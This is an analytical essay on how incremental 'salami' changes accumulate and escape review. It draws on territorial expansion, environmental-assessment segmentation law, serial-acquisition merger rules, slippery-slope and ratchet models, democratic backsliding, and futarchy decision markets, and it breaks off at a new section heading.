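Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, asked when a government would choose to expand this way. In his model, the government's rival does not know how much more it wants, and can retaliate with sanctions as well as war. The tactic appeals most when retaliation would hurt the rival badly and probably would not reverse the gain. It also helps if the grab is easy to carry out, if the rival can be persuaded that it is the last, and if it in fact opens the way to more. The last two conditions conflict, because each further grab makes the reassurance harder to believe.

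His main historical case is the American annexation of Florida. Spain held the territory with a handful of weak forts while rebellions spread through the rest of its empire. In 1810 President Madison sent an agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison annexed the district, citing the disorder. The United States took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured almost every remaining Spanish fort, officially exceeding his orders. Spain ceded Florida the following year in return for a fixed border further west and American payment of up to $5 million in private claims. American leaders had disowned several of the seizures while keeping what they gained from them. The new border did not last, and by mid-century the United States had annexed everything from Texas to California.

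Russia used similar methods in Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014, including troops in unmarked uniforms whom President Putin described as local self-defence groups. Crimea differs in that Putin probably expected to be punished. Maass's model allows for a state to act despite expecting punishment when the gain is valuable and hard to reverse. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister put the cost of sanctions at more than $100 billion, and Russia still held Crimea.

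Maass chose both cases because they fitted his model, so they illustrate the five conditions but don't really test them. A fair test would include governments that met the conditions but didn't use salami tactics, or that used the tactics and failed. The evidence that the method is common is better. Maass cites the political scientist Dan Altman, who found that states had gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as through threats since the First World War.

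His advice is to act before a slice is taken. Once the facts on the ground have changed, the defender has to start the fight, often over something too small to justify one. Troops or fortifications already in place leave that decision with the attacker. The equivalent for a public authority is to look at the whole plan before approving the first part of it, because repealing a small part later will seldom seem worth the trouble. (The same logic applies to elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power one at a time.)

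### Judging linked changes as one

Several areas of law already try to do this. The difficulty lies in deciding which changes belong together.

**Environmental assessment in the European Union.** Since the 1980s, an EU directive has required governments to study the environmental effects of certain large projects before approving them. Developers can try to avoid this by dividing a project into parts that are each too small to require a study. Ireland, for example, required a study of peat extraction only for projects of 50 hectares or more. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that developers must not escape the directive by splitting projects. It also held that a country cannot set limits that exempt a whole group of projects if their combined effects are likely to be significant.

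In *Commission v Spain* (2004), the Spanish government argued that a 13.2-kilometre stretch of track was too short to count as a long-distance railway. The court rejected the argument because the stretch was part of a longer line between Valencia and Tarragona. It took the same approach in 2009 to a power line from Italy into Austria. Only 7.4 kilometres of the line lay in Austria, below the 15-kilometre threshold for an assessment, but the Austrian authorities still had to assess their part because the whole line exceeded the threshold.

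A railway or a power line is easy to recognise as a single project because its pieces join up on a map. For housing estates and roads, national courts have had to work out their own tests. In *Wingfield* (2019), an English judge listed four factors: whether the developments have the same owner, whether the authority is deciding on them at the same time, whether one depends on the other to function, and whether each could go ahead alone. A developer who knows this list can set up a second company, wait a year before the next application, or find a separate justification for each part.

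A separate justification can also be genuine. In *Larkfleet* (2015), the English Court of Appeal allowed a council to treat a link road and a nearby housing development as two projects, partly because the road was also meant to relieve traffic in the town. The council still had to consider their combined effects. This compromise is useful because officials can count the total harm without first proving that two proposals are one project.

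**Segmentation in the United States.** The National Environmental Policy Act requires American federal agencies to study the effects of major projects. Lawyers call splitting a project improperly "segmentation". Regulations from 1978 required agencies to study "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not proceed without the other, or if both were parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification. Courts often ask whether one part has independent utility, meaning that the agency would have a good reason to build it even if nobody built the rest.

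*Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) involved a clear failure of that test. The US Forest Service had studied a logging road in Idaho without studying the timber sales that were the reason for building it, and an appeals court made it consider the road and the sales together. *Delaware Riverkeeper* (2014) was closer to slicing in the ordinary sense. A company had upgraded one gas pipeline through four projects in quick succession, and the federal regulator had reviewed each separately. The court found that the projects were physically and financially connected and overlapped in time, so the regulator should have reviewed them together.

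In 2018, however, the same court accepted separate reviews of three pipeline projects in New England, largely because the regulator had not been considering them at the same time. A company can thus reduce the risk that a court will reject separate reviews by finishing one project before applying for the next.

The Supreme Court gave agencies still more discretion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court faulted the board for not properly studying the extra drilling the line would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere. All eight participating justices disagreed. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if those effects are foreseeable, and that judges should largely defer to the agency on where one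 project ends and another begins.

The case was about oil wells owned by others, and nobody had accused the railway's backers of dividing their own project, so the rule against segmentation survives. But deference to agencies makes the rule harder to enforce, because an agency that wants to approve a project has an interest in describing its parts as separate. The White House office that wrote the 1978 regulations also withdrew them in 2025, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures. Even a successful challenge has limited effect, because the act requires only a study. An agency may find that the whole series does serious harm and still approve it.

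**Serial acquisitions.** A large company can come to dominate a market by buying dozens of rivals, each too small to prompt a review by the competition authority. The EU's merger rules add up deals made within two years, but only deals between the same parties, so they don't add up one company's purchases of forty veterinary practices from forty different owners.

Under Australia's new merger rules, mandatory since 1 January 2026, buyers must notify the competition authority, the ACCC, and wait for approval if a deal exceeds certain thresholds. The thresholds apply to a series of purchases as well as to a single one. Figures are annual turnover in Australia unless the table gives another measure.

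| Size of buyer | Single purchase | Purchases over three years, added together |
|---|---|---|
| At least A$200 million, including the target | Target has A$50 million, or the deal is worth A$250 million worldwide | Targets have A$50 million in total |
| At least A$500 million, without the target | Target has A$10 million | Targets have A$10 million in total |

Purchases count towards the same total if the targets sell the same or substitutable goods or services, wherever in the country they sell them. The ACCC does not need to prove a plan. If a buyer in the first row buys six clinics with A$9 million each over two years, the sixth brings the total to A$54 million and the buyer must notify the ACCC. The ACCC may then judge the combined effect of all six on competition, although the sixth alone might have had little effect.

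Lawyers can still argue about which services are substitutable, and the rules for adding up purchases exempt targets with turnover below A$2 million. The simplest way round the rule is to spread purchases over time. A company with A$250 million of turnover could buy one rival a year, each with turnover of A$12 million. No three-year period would contain more than four of these purchases, or A$48 million in total, so after ten years the company would have bought A$120 million of turnover without having to notify any of the purchases.

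Officials can apply a fixed window without guessing at anyone's intentions, whereas the environmental tests often require such guesses. But old purchases drop out of the sum, so the three-year window only limits how fast a company can grow through a series of purchases. Limiting its total growth would require a running total that never resets. The designer of a decision market would face the same choice between a fixed window and a running total if a trader asked a shared treasury for a small payment every month.

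## Why small steps go unnoticed and are seldom undone

Small steps can add up without anyone planning it if steps in one direction are easier to take than steps back. This process is called a ratchet. Suppose an institution has n opportunities to change a policy. Each time, it takes a step of size d forward with probability p or an equal step back with probability q, and otherwise leaves the policy alone. The expected drift is n(p − q)d, so even a small difference between p and q adds up as n grows.

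A gap between p and q shows a ratchet only if it remains when the reasons for going forward and back are equally strong. Otherwise, the gap may exist because people want more of something. Say a government goes through 50 emergencies and 50 quiet periods, and each quiet period is as good a reason to give up a power as each emergency was to take one. If it takes a power in 30 of the emergencies and gives one up in 10 of the quiet periods, it ends up with 20 more powers than it started with, and the balance of reasons does not explain the increase.

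### Government growth after crises

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument of this kind in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. He held that the US federal government grew in the 20th century mainly because of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each crisis it raised taxes, started spending programmes and took on regulatory powers. It gave up much of this afterwards, but never all. Econlib's *Government Growth* adds that wartime powers tend to survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

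Testing this requires an estimate of what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose public spending is 10% of national income and would rise by 0.2 percentage points a year without a war. A war pushes it to 40%, and ten years after the war began it has settled at 14%. Spending has risen by four points, but two of them would have come without the war, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the war's effect by two points.

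Econlib (2014) quotes an objection along these lines from the economist Tyler Cowen. The post's author had believed Higgs's account for over a decade, and the objection persuaded him to abandon it. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, but its government is one of the largest in the developed world relative to the economy. Many Western governments were also well on their way to becoming larger before 1914. This is a good argument against crises as the main cause of big government, but it does not rule out a ratchet, since a war could still have a lasting effect on a government that was growing anyway.

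Durevall and Henrekson (2011) used Swedish and British data going back to the early 19th century to test the ratchet and its main rival, Wagner's Law, which holds that government spending grows as countries become richer. The title of their paper, *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, suggests they thought neither theory could provide a general explanation. Others still defend the ratchet, including Novak (2025), who applies it to recent crises in *Endogenous Ratcheting*.

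The answer also depends on what one counts. According to the Independent Institute, the US federal government had 1.9 million employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024. The population more than doubled, so federal employment per person fell by about 30%, while state and local employment grew enormously. A count of regulations or legal powers might give a quite different result. Higgs's argument is strongest for particular policies, like rent control, that outlived the emergency that justified them.

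### How an adoption margin keeps mistakes in place

An adoption margin can by itself make small harmful changes hard to undo. Suppose any change, including a repeal, needs a forecast gain of at least 2 points in measured welfare, W. The market forecasts that a reform will raise W by 3 points, so it passes, but it actually lowers W by 1.5. Repealing it would gain only 1.5 points, so a repeal proposal would fail even if everyone now agreed on the figures. Twenty such reforms would lower W by 30 points, and all twenty would remain in place.

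This also happens to changes that were good when they passed. Rent control might raise W by 3 points during a wartime housing shortage and lower it by 1.5 in peacetime. It would pass during the war and stay in force afterward, so Higgs's pattern can occur even if no officials are trying to keep their powers.

Repealing all twenty reforms in a single proposal would gain 30 points, but someone would first have to work out which twenty were responsible. That could be difficult, because differences of less than two points may be noise.

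The obvious fix is to make repeal easier, for example by requiring no margin, but this also makes good changes easier to lose. Suppose forecasts of a repeal's effects have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. A reform whose true value is 2 points would then fail a zero-margin repeal test about 2.3% of the time. If an opponent proposes repeal every month, with fresh errors each time, the reform has a 24% chance of being repealed within a year. With the two-point margin, its chance of being repealed within a year would be about 1 in 2,600.

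The same errors would weaken the ratchet, since a proposal to repeal a reform that does 1.5 points of harm would clear the two-point margin by luck about 31% of the time. Mistakes therefore last longest where forecasts of repeal are accurate or where nobody proposes it. A sensible compromise might be to test each reform once after a trial year, with no margin required for repeal. That would remove about 93% of the reforms that do 1.5 points of harm and only 2.3% of those that do 2 points of good.

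It is also hard to say what counts as a repeal. A ban on linking government databases is a new policy, so it would need a forecast gain of 2 points to pass. Lifting the ban would be a repeal and would need almost no forecast gain. Safeguards would then be easier to remove than to create.

### How one approval makes the next one easier

So far p has stayed the same from one step to the next. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways it can rise after each approval. He was interested in cases where someone who likes a first step, A, should worry that it will lead to a second step, B, that they dislike.

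**Lower costs.** Volokh's *Slippery Slope June* opens with the claim that gun registration might lead to gun confiscation. With a register, the police know whose homes to search, so confiscation becomes cheaper. Suppose a register costs 100 to build, confiscation costs another 50 once the register exists, and a majority thinks confiscation is worth 120. Without a register, the whole scheme costs 150 and fails. If the government has already built the register to help solve crimes, confiscation costs only 50 and passes without anyone having to change their opinion of it.

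A law can change people's attitudes because many people infer from its existence that the reasons for it are probably sound. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* points out that the effect depends on what people take those reasons to be. If they think the government registered guns because private ownership is dangerous, they may become more willing to accept confiscation, but if they think the aim was to trace stolen guns, the register gives them no particular reason to accept it.

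**Tolerance of small changes.** People have limited time and may not think a minor extension of a rule they already live with is worth fighting. Schelling's trespasser relies on this when he turns an unanswered trespass into a precedent. Volokh's *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives an example from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 a local health official denied that there was a "slippery slope" from restricting cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places, saying the concern was children's access to the machines. Her commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns.

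**Shifts in political power.** A decision can change who makes later ones. Volokh, in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, imagines a country that lets noncitizen immigrants vote. If they tend to oppose laws that exclude noncitizens from benefits, their votes may lead to more benefits for noncitizens. This is a domestic version of Fearon's contested territory, where each concession changes the odds in the next dispute.

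The usual reply is that none of this makes B inevitable. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another legal analysis of slippery slopes, accepts this, treating one step as making the next more likely but not necessarily very likely. In the Princeton case, the official's reassurance proved unreliable, but the rule on machines may not have caused the later ban, since attitudes to smoking were changing across the country.

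The legal scholar Frederick Schauer had noted in 1985 that the other side can usually make a slippery slope argument too. Rejecting gun registration might also set a precedent, against any gun regulation. And a first step may reduce demand for a second, if registration solves enough crimes that few people still want confiscation. Volokh's mechanisms are all plausible, but we can't tell from them how much p rises after a typical approval, or whether it rises. Volokh listed empirical research among the work still to be done.

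People who support one policy change may vote against it because they expect it to lead to another they oppose, even if that second change would never come. Volokh, in *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, calls the loss of a good first change the "slippery slope inefficiency". A believable limit on the whole series of changes could therefore let some useful reforms through.

### Why gradual change stops looking like change

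An institution is unlikely to reverse a drift that nobody has noticed. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly gave one reason why drift goes unnoticed in a 1995 essay on what he called "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own careers as normal and measures losses from there, so the baseline moves without anyone choosing to move it. If stocks fall by 20% during each career, every generation reports that a fifth of the fish have gone, but after five generations two-thirds of the original stock has gone. Pauly relied on argument and anecdote, and part of his point was that scientists should take old fishermen's stories more seriously as evidence.

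**Unusual weather.** In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly people can stop finding unusual temperatures remarkable within a single lifetime. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that week in 1981–1990. They allowed for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

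People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off. After more than five years of the same unusual cold, they no longer remarked on it. The results are consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather of the previous two to eight years, with years two to four counting most.

People might stop remarking on the cold because they have bought better coats. To test this, Moore and colleagues looked at the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people were apparently no longer surprised by the temperatures but were just as uncomfortable.

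The team then applied the moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. Warming over the century is very large relative to 1981–2010, but stays only slightly above zero relative to what people would be used to by then, and about 26% of years would seem cooler than expected. This result probably overstates public ignorance, because someone who has stopped posting about hot summers may still know that summers used to be cooler.

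**Frozen lakes.** Showing people the whole record helps, but its form matters too. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 799 people about an invented town with a lake. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends in the two graphs were equally strong. On a scale of 1 to 10, the temperature group rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6, and the lake group rated it at 7.5. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 6.7 and 7.8.

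A further experiment with 398 people suggested why. The researchers asked whether the data contained a sudden shift, and 73% of those who saw the lake graph said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither dataset had one, because both were generated with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw a sudden shift also rated the impact higher.

An institution could use this by reporting each year whether a service still met an old standard, such as whether the last train still ran, along with the average delay. But a yes-or-no record makes a slow decline look sudden, so people may look for a single decision to blame when there was none.

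**Gradual cheating.** Neither of these studies involved people whose job was to approve each step. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tried to test people in that role. In their first experiment, 76 people used pictures of jars of pennies to decide whether to approve someone else's estimate of the contents. Approving meant signing a statement that the estimate was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but faced a one-in-ten chance of a check and a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off.

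The jars always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. Those who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% in the other group. In a second experiment, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%.

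These results no longer deserve much weight, though they appealed to many people because they seemed to show that auditors miss slow fraud. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original results, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

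Another team, led by David Welsh, ran four experiments on people's own cheating. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people were more likely to cheat when the stakes were small and the misdeeds easy to rationalise. This finding concerns the person taking the steps, so it cannot replace the lost result about the person approving them. It is still plausible that gradual misconduct gets past inspectors more easily, but the experimental evidence is weak.

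### Democratic backsliding

Political scientists use the term democratic backsliding for the gradual weakening of checks on elected leaders, such as courts, parliaments and fair elections. A leader who controls the election commission is harder to remove, which makes further steps easier to take and earlier ones harder to undo. Voters may also judge each step by what they have come to expect of the leader, so a small step may go unnoticed.

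Grillo and Prato's *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* presents a model in which an attack on democratic norms can make a leader more popular even though most voters dislike such attacks. The leader first decides whether to challenge the norms. Voters then form an expectation of how far he will go. Finally, he either escalates fully or partly retreats. Voters judge him by both the result and how it differs from what they expected.

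For example, a voter who gains nothing from the leader's policies might lose 1 unit from full escalation and 0.35 from a partial retreat. After the challenge, she thinks there is a 70% chance of full escalation, so she expects to lose about 0.8. If he retreats, she is relieved to lose 0.45 less than she expected. If a unit of relief counts as much as a unit of loss, her opinion of him ends up 0.10 higher than if he had left the norms alone. If she had known he would retreat, she would have felt the loss but no relief.

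The trick therefore depends on uncertainty about what the leader wants, which Grillo and Prato associate with weak parties and leaders who rely on personal appeal. In their model, polarisation makes attacks rarer but more severe. They become rarer because voters respond less to the leader's conduct, so he has less to gain from the trick.

They found the same pattern in opinion polls. In August 2019, Boris Johnson's government suspended the British parliament for five weeks. The public opposed the suspension by 46% to 30%, and Johnson's net approval fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. The Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson said he would respect the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval was +2%. In Turkey, voters opposed the annulment of Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election by 36 points. President Erdoğan accepted the opposition's victory in the repeat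 election, and his net approval rose from −6.6% in April to +1.3% in September.

The polls are consistent with relief but do not isolate it, because both leaders were also dealing with other events, above all Brexit in Johnson's case. The court, rather than Johnson, also reversed the suspension. The model covers only one challenge. If a leader repeated the manoeuvre several times, voters would presumably come to expect the retreat and stop feeling relieved. The model therefore explains how a leader might get away with a step or two better than how one might get away with a long series.

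In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) tested longer series in an experiment with 4,234 American adults. They read about a hypothetical state governor who shared their party and policy views. The governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election. Different groups saw six undemocratic actions in rising, falling or mixed order of severity, and a comparison group saw six controversial but democratic actions. The mildest undemocratic action was stopping election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities, and the worst was proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission.

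Most respondents eventually voted to remove the undemocratic governor, even though they agreed with him on policy. They did so sooner when he started with the worst action and became milder. This suggests that a leader does better by starting small than by shocking voters first.

Voters' fixed standards can explain only part of this result, however. A voter who objects only to abolishing the election commission would remove the governor after the first action in the falling order and after the sixth in the rising order, even after noticing every earlier step. But the mixed order began with ruling by executive order, the third-worst action, so voters with fixed standards should have reacted to it sooner than to the rising order. Yeung found that it could protect the governor about as well.

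The recall election also remained available throughout the experiment. In real politics, a delay of six steps may give a leader enough time to change the rules for removing him. One preparatory step might be a bill letting the state legislature review vote counts, which has no visible effect until the legislature rejects a result. Clayton, a political scientist then at Stanford, found that citizens are bad at anticipating power grabs like this.

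Voters do sometimes reverse the process. Yeung notes that Poles re-elected President Duda in 2020 but removed his Law and Justice party from power at the next parliamentary election, on a record turnout. Turkish voters punished Erdoğan's party in Istanbul in 2019 but later failed to remove Erdoğan himself. Riedl and McCoy (2025) introduce 15 case studies of backsliding, and in some of them democratic forces partly reversed it. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) treats recovery as a separate problem from preventing or resisting the damage, while *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr 2025) is much more pessimistic. Even partial reversals mean that q is above zero, but if a government undoes six of its predecessor's ten steps, the next leader starts with four already in place.

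## Whether a decision market prices the whole series

Voters are bad at seeing where a small change leads, but traders in a decision market make money by seeing it early. If a harmless-looking change will lead to nine worse ones, traders who realise this should pay less for a contract that is void unless the change passes. With enough such traders, the first change fails, which prevents the rest.

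The mechanism is simple enough. A contract conditional on adoption pays according to what happens in a world where the institution adopted the change, and that world includes all the later changes. The gap between the two prices is therefore:

gap = direct effect of the change + sum over later changes of (chance if this one passes − chance if it fails) × effect of the later change

A later change that is equally likely whether or not the policy is adopted doesn't affect the gap between the market's prices for adoption and rejection. The chances may differ because adoption causes the later change, as when a gun register makes confiscation easier. They may also differ because adoption is evidence of something that was already true, such as weak opposition. Traders profit from accounting for both, so the prices alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

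### The dispute over small payments

A 2026 exchange about this, which followed the post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, concerned asset futarchy, which measures welfare by the price of an organisation's own token. A proposal passes if the token's price conditional on the proposal passing (the PASS price) is at least 2% higher than its price conditional on the proposal failing (the FAIL price).

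Suppose someone asks for a payment that would lower the token's value by 1%. If FAIL trades at 100, PASS should trade at 99, but the proposal passes only if PASS reaches 102. PASS would have to be overpriced by 3 points, perhaps because too few people bother to sell.

One commenter thought traders would mark such a proposal down by much more than 1%. Someone had asked the cooperative behind Kleros, an online arbitration service, to hire him as a developer for more than the market rate, though it had no vacancy and was ending contracts to save money. The commenter put the direct loss at perhaps 1 or 2%, but would have valued the token 5 to 10% lower if the request passed. At a 10% discount, the price would have to be wrong by 12 points for the payment to go through.

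The argument comes from the economist David Friedman's *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994). Two farmers live without any law, and a stream runs between their farms. They can settle on the stream as the boundary because it is a Schelling point, a line that stands out from the other possible lines. If the stronger farmer demands a small tribute, the weaker one can credibly refuse, even if fighting would hurt him more than paying. Zero is the only amount that stands out, and once he has paid something, there is no natural limit to what the other can demand. Friedman's farmer refuses because more demands would follow, a prospect that doesn't stop Fearon's defender from giving way.

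The post's author replied that the boundary in asset futarchy always stays in force because the 2% test applies afresh to every proposal, so approving one bad payment does not make it arbitrary to refuse the next. The commenter answered that a trader doesn't know whether bad payments can pass in a given organisation, and seeing one pass suggests they can. The author accepted this as evidence but asked why the weakness should last from one proposal to the next.

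### Ten payments in a row

Suppose a token starts at 100 points and each of ten proposals would lower its price by 1 point if passed. If the first proposal's result decides whether the other nine all pass or all fail with it, the gap between the token's pass and fail prices for the first proposal is 10 points. If the first result doesn't affect the later proposals' chances of passing, the gap is 1 point, however high those chances are.

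The commenter's argument from evidence lies between these. Suppose traders think there is a 10% chance that the organisation is weak, in which case each payment passes 90% of the time. If the organisation is sound, each passes 5% of the time. If the first payment passes, the chance that the organisation is weak rises to 67%, and traders expect 5.5 of the other nine to pass. If the first payment fails, they expect about 0.5 of the other nine to pass. Counting the first payment, the gap between the two cases is about 6 points, and only 1 of those comes from that payment.

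The table continues the series on the assumption that every earlier payment passed. It shows how many points lower PASS should be than FAIL.

| Payment being decided | Passing the first ends all resistance | Passing changes nothing | Passing is evidence of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Fifth to tenth | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

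Even on the assumptions most favourable to the commenter, the extra discount protects only the start of the series. By the fourth payment traders are almost sure that the organisation is weak. They have already lowered both prices to allow for the payments to come, so the gap between the prices gives almost no further warning. (The example holds the chances of passing constant, although a large discount would attract sellers and so reduce them.)

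A discount of 5 to 10% also requires a big shift in expectations. If each payment is 1 point, approving the first would have to make each of the other nine 44 to 100 percentage points more likely. If 99 more payments might follow, making each one 4 percentage points more likely would be enough for a 5% discount, so the commenter's figure is more plausible for an organisation that expects to face such requests for years.

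Thin trading could make the weakness last, since an organisation that few people follow this month will probably have few followers next month. A reply under *Votes as buy orders*, a proposal to combine token voting with futarchy, describes a related problem. If a proposal seems almost certain to fail, nobody has a reason to commit money against it, so some such proposals must eventually pass. If each bad payment has a 5% chance of approval, even a sound organisation has a 40% chance of approving at least one of ten. A single approval is therefore weaker evidence that an organisation is unsound if it has already refused many such payments.

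Approval may also encourage more attempts by showing proposers that they can succeed. The two sides agreed on this but not on how much it matters. The author pointed out that if submitting a proposal is nearly free, people will already be submitting anything with a chance of passing. Approval could prompt more new attempts if there is a fee, because the fee will have held some people back. *Votes as buy orders* includes a suggestion to charge 1% of the sum requested, which would deter anyone who thinks the chance of success is below 1%. But a bad approval may also lead to closer scrutiny and stricter admission rules, so it could raise or lower later payments overall.

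Traders can also foresee the whole series without the PASS price falling far enough to stop it. A holder who thinks a payment would cut the token's value by 8%, but who privately values the token at 15% above the market price, still has no reason to sell.

### Random decisions remove the protection

When the discount reflects evidence of weakness, it comes from decision selection bias, the difference between how things turn out when an institution adopts a change and what the change itself causes. A coin game shows how large the bias can be. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, the organiser reveals what B is before the market closes, and only the coin with the higher price is flipped. Bets on the other are void. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson describes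 a real trial of this game in which B's price was far above A's before the reveal. Traders knew that B was slightly less likely to land heads, but also that a bet on B would count only if B turned out to be the coin that always lands heads.

In the ten-payment example, the bias happens to help. Passing the first payment directly causes 1 point of the 6-point gap, and the other 5 reflect a weakness that exists whether or not this payment passes.

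The usual solution is to make some of the decisions at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the action with the best forecast does not always reward honest forecasting, but a rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen can, even if the best-looking action gets a very high probability. The gatekeeper post proposes a version in which the organisation cancels most markets and follows their recommendations, then decides the remaining proposals by coin toss and lets their markets pay out. A payment that passes on a coin toss reveals nothing about the organisation, so traders expect the same number of later payments whether it passes or fails, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 1.

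Even with coin tosses, prices would still include discounts for harm that adoption actually causes. For example, if making one payment encouraged proposers enough to make each of the nine later payments 20 percentage points more likely, the gap would be 2.8 points.

Hanson's own proposal, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is milder. He suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, because dropping a few good changes does much less harm than adopting changes the market has rejected. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased. A commenter asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the decision having been random.

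With ordinary FAIL contracts, the 5% rule only reduces the gap for the first payment in a series from 6.0 points to 5.7, because nearly all rejections still come from the market and still suggest a sound organisation. If FAIL contracts paid out only after a random rejection, both prices would be estimates for an organisation whose market had just approved a bad payment, and the gap would be 1 point. Ordinary contracts therefore keep most of the bias and most of the protection that the stricter contracts would remove.

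Hanson's other remedy would probably have the same effect as the strict version. He argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides, so the institution should run the market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. But by then traders can see whether a bad payment is about to pass, and if so, both prices already reflect their lower opinion of the organisation.

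The gatekeeper post concludes that the protection is a trade-off and cannot replace a trusted reviewer. Keeping the bias also helps proposals that will pass only if good news arrives, and their proposers can exploit that.

### What the price leaves out

A decision market does not price anything outside its measure of welfare. In the earlier example of linked databases, each link raised measured welfare by 0.5 and lowered privacy by 1. If the first of ten links makes the other nine possible and traders expect them all to pass, the market price values the first link at 5 points, ten times its direct effect, and leaves out the 10 points of privacy lost. The traders' foresight makes this series more likely to start. More generally, if the approval rule works, every later change that passes will raise the measure, so traders should value the first step more highly because of the changes that will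 follow. They have reason to value it less only if they expect the rule to make mistakes or circumstances to change.

A market that settles on a set date doesn't price what happens later. In a 2025 trial by Optimism, a blockchain network, forecasters predicted how much grants would increase deposits over 84 days. If the ten payments came 30 days apart, an 84-day market on the first would cover only two of the other nine, so a 10-point gap would shrink to 3 points. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) distinguishes markets on the organisation's token price from markets on specific indicators, such as money raised. A token price is better suited to pricing a series because it has no closing date. However, the paper rejects it for young science organisations because their tokens trade thinly and move with the wider crypto market.

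After nine payments, the market compares a token worth 90 with one worth 91, so neither price shows how far the token has already fallen from 100.

This also prevents the market from sticking to a policy across proposals. The gatekeeper post describes a hypothetical organisation that pays a firm to keep its token easy to trade. The firm asks for $500,000 to renew a service worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw if refused. The threat lowers the FAIL price from 1.00 to 0.965. Traders set the PASS price at 0.99, which already accounts for the bad precedent, and the proposal passes because it needs only 0.984. Never paying might be the better policy, since firms would then have no reason to make threats, but the market compares only paying with refusing this time.

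### What working markets have shown

No one seems to have tested whether a live decision market prices a series of linked proposals. In the best-known successes, the market rejected a single demand. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* reports that in August 2026 a proposal to take $1.57 million from Umbra, a privacy project, failed with PASS priced 17% below FAIL. That was almost the whole treasury, so traders didn't need to consider what proposals might follow.

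A smaller case is more informative. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that MetaDAO's market rejected a sale of new tokens to two investment firms at 30 to 40% below the market price. The sale would have diluted existing holders by 7 to 8%, which at that discount is a direct loss of 2 or 3% of their holdings' value, before any benefit from the money raised. A market can therefore reject a loss not much larger than those in the dispute. But the outcome doesn't show whether traders also considered later discounted sales, and the proposal needed to show a gain to pass anyway.

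Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* covers one round in which forecasters chose five of 22 projects. Their forecasts for the five winners totaled about $239 million in new deposits, which was roughly $200 million too high. They bet play money, which may explain much of the error. But indirect effects on later decisions are presumably harder to forecast than the direct effects they got wrong. *Futarchy in decentralized science* tested past proposals one at a time, using values that its authors estimated themselves, and ran no live markets.

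Decision markets may work worst for small steps. Blockworks argues that futarchy seems useful only for decisions big enough to move the price, and gives a change of mascot as an example of one traders would ignore. If a change is too small for traders to price by itself, they will price it as part of a series only if they already expect the series.

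## Repeated approval within a margin: drugs, medical devices and software updates

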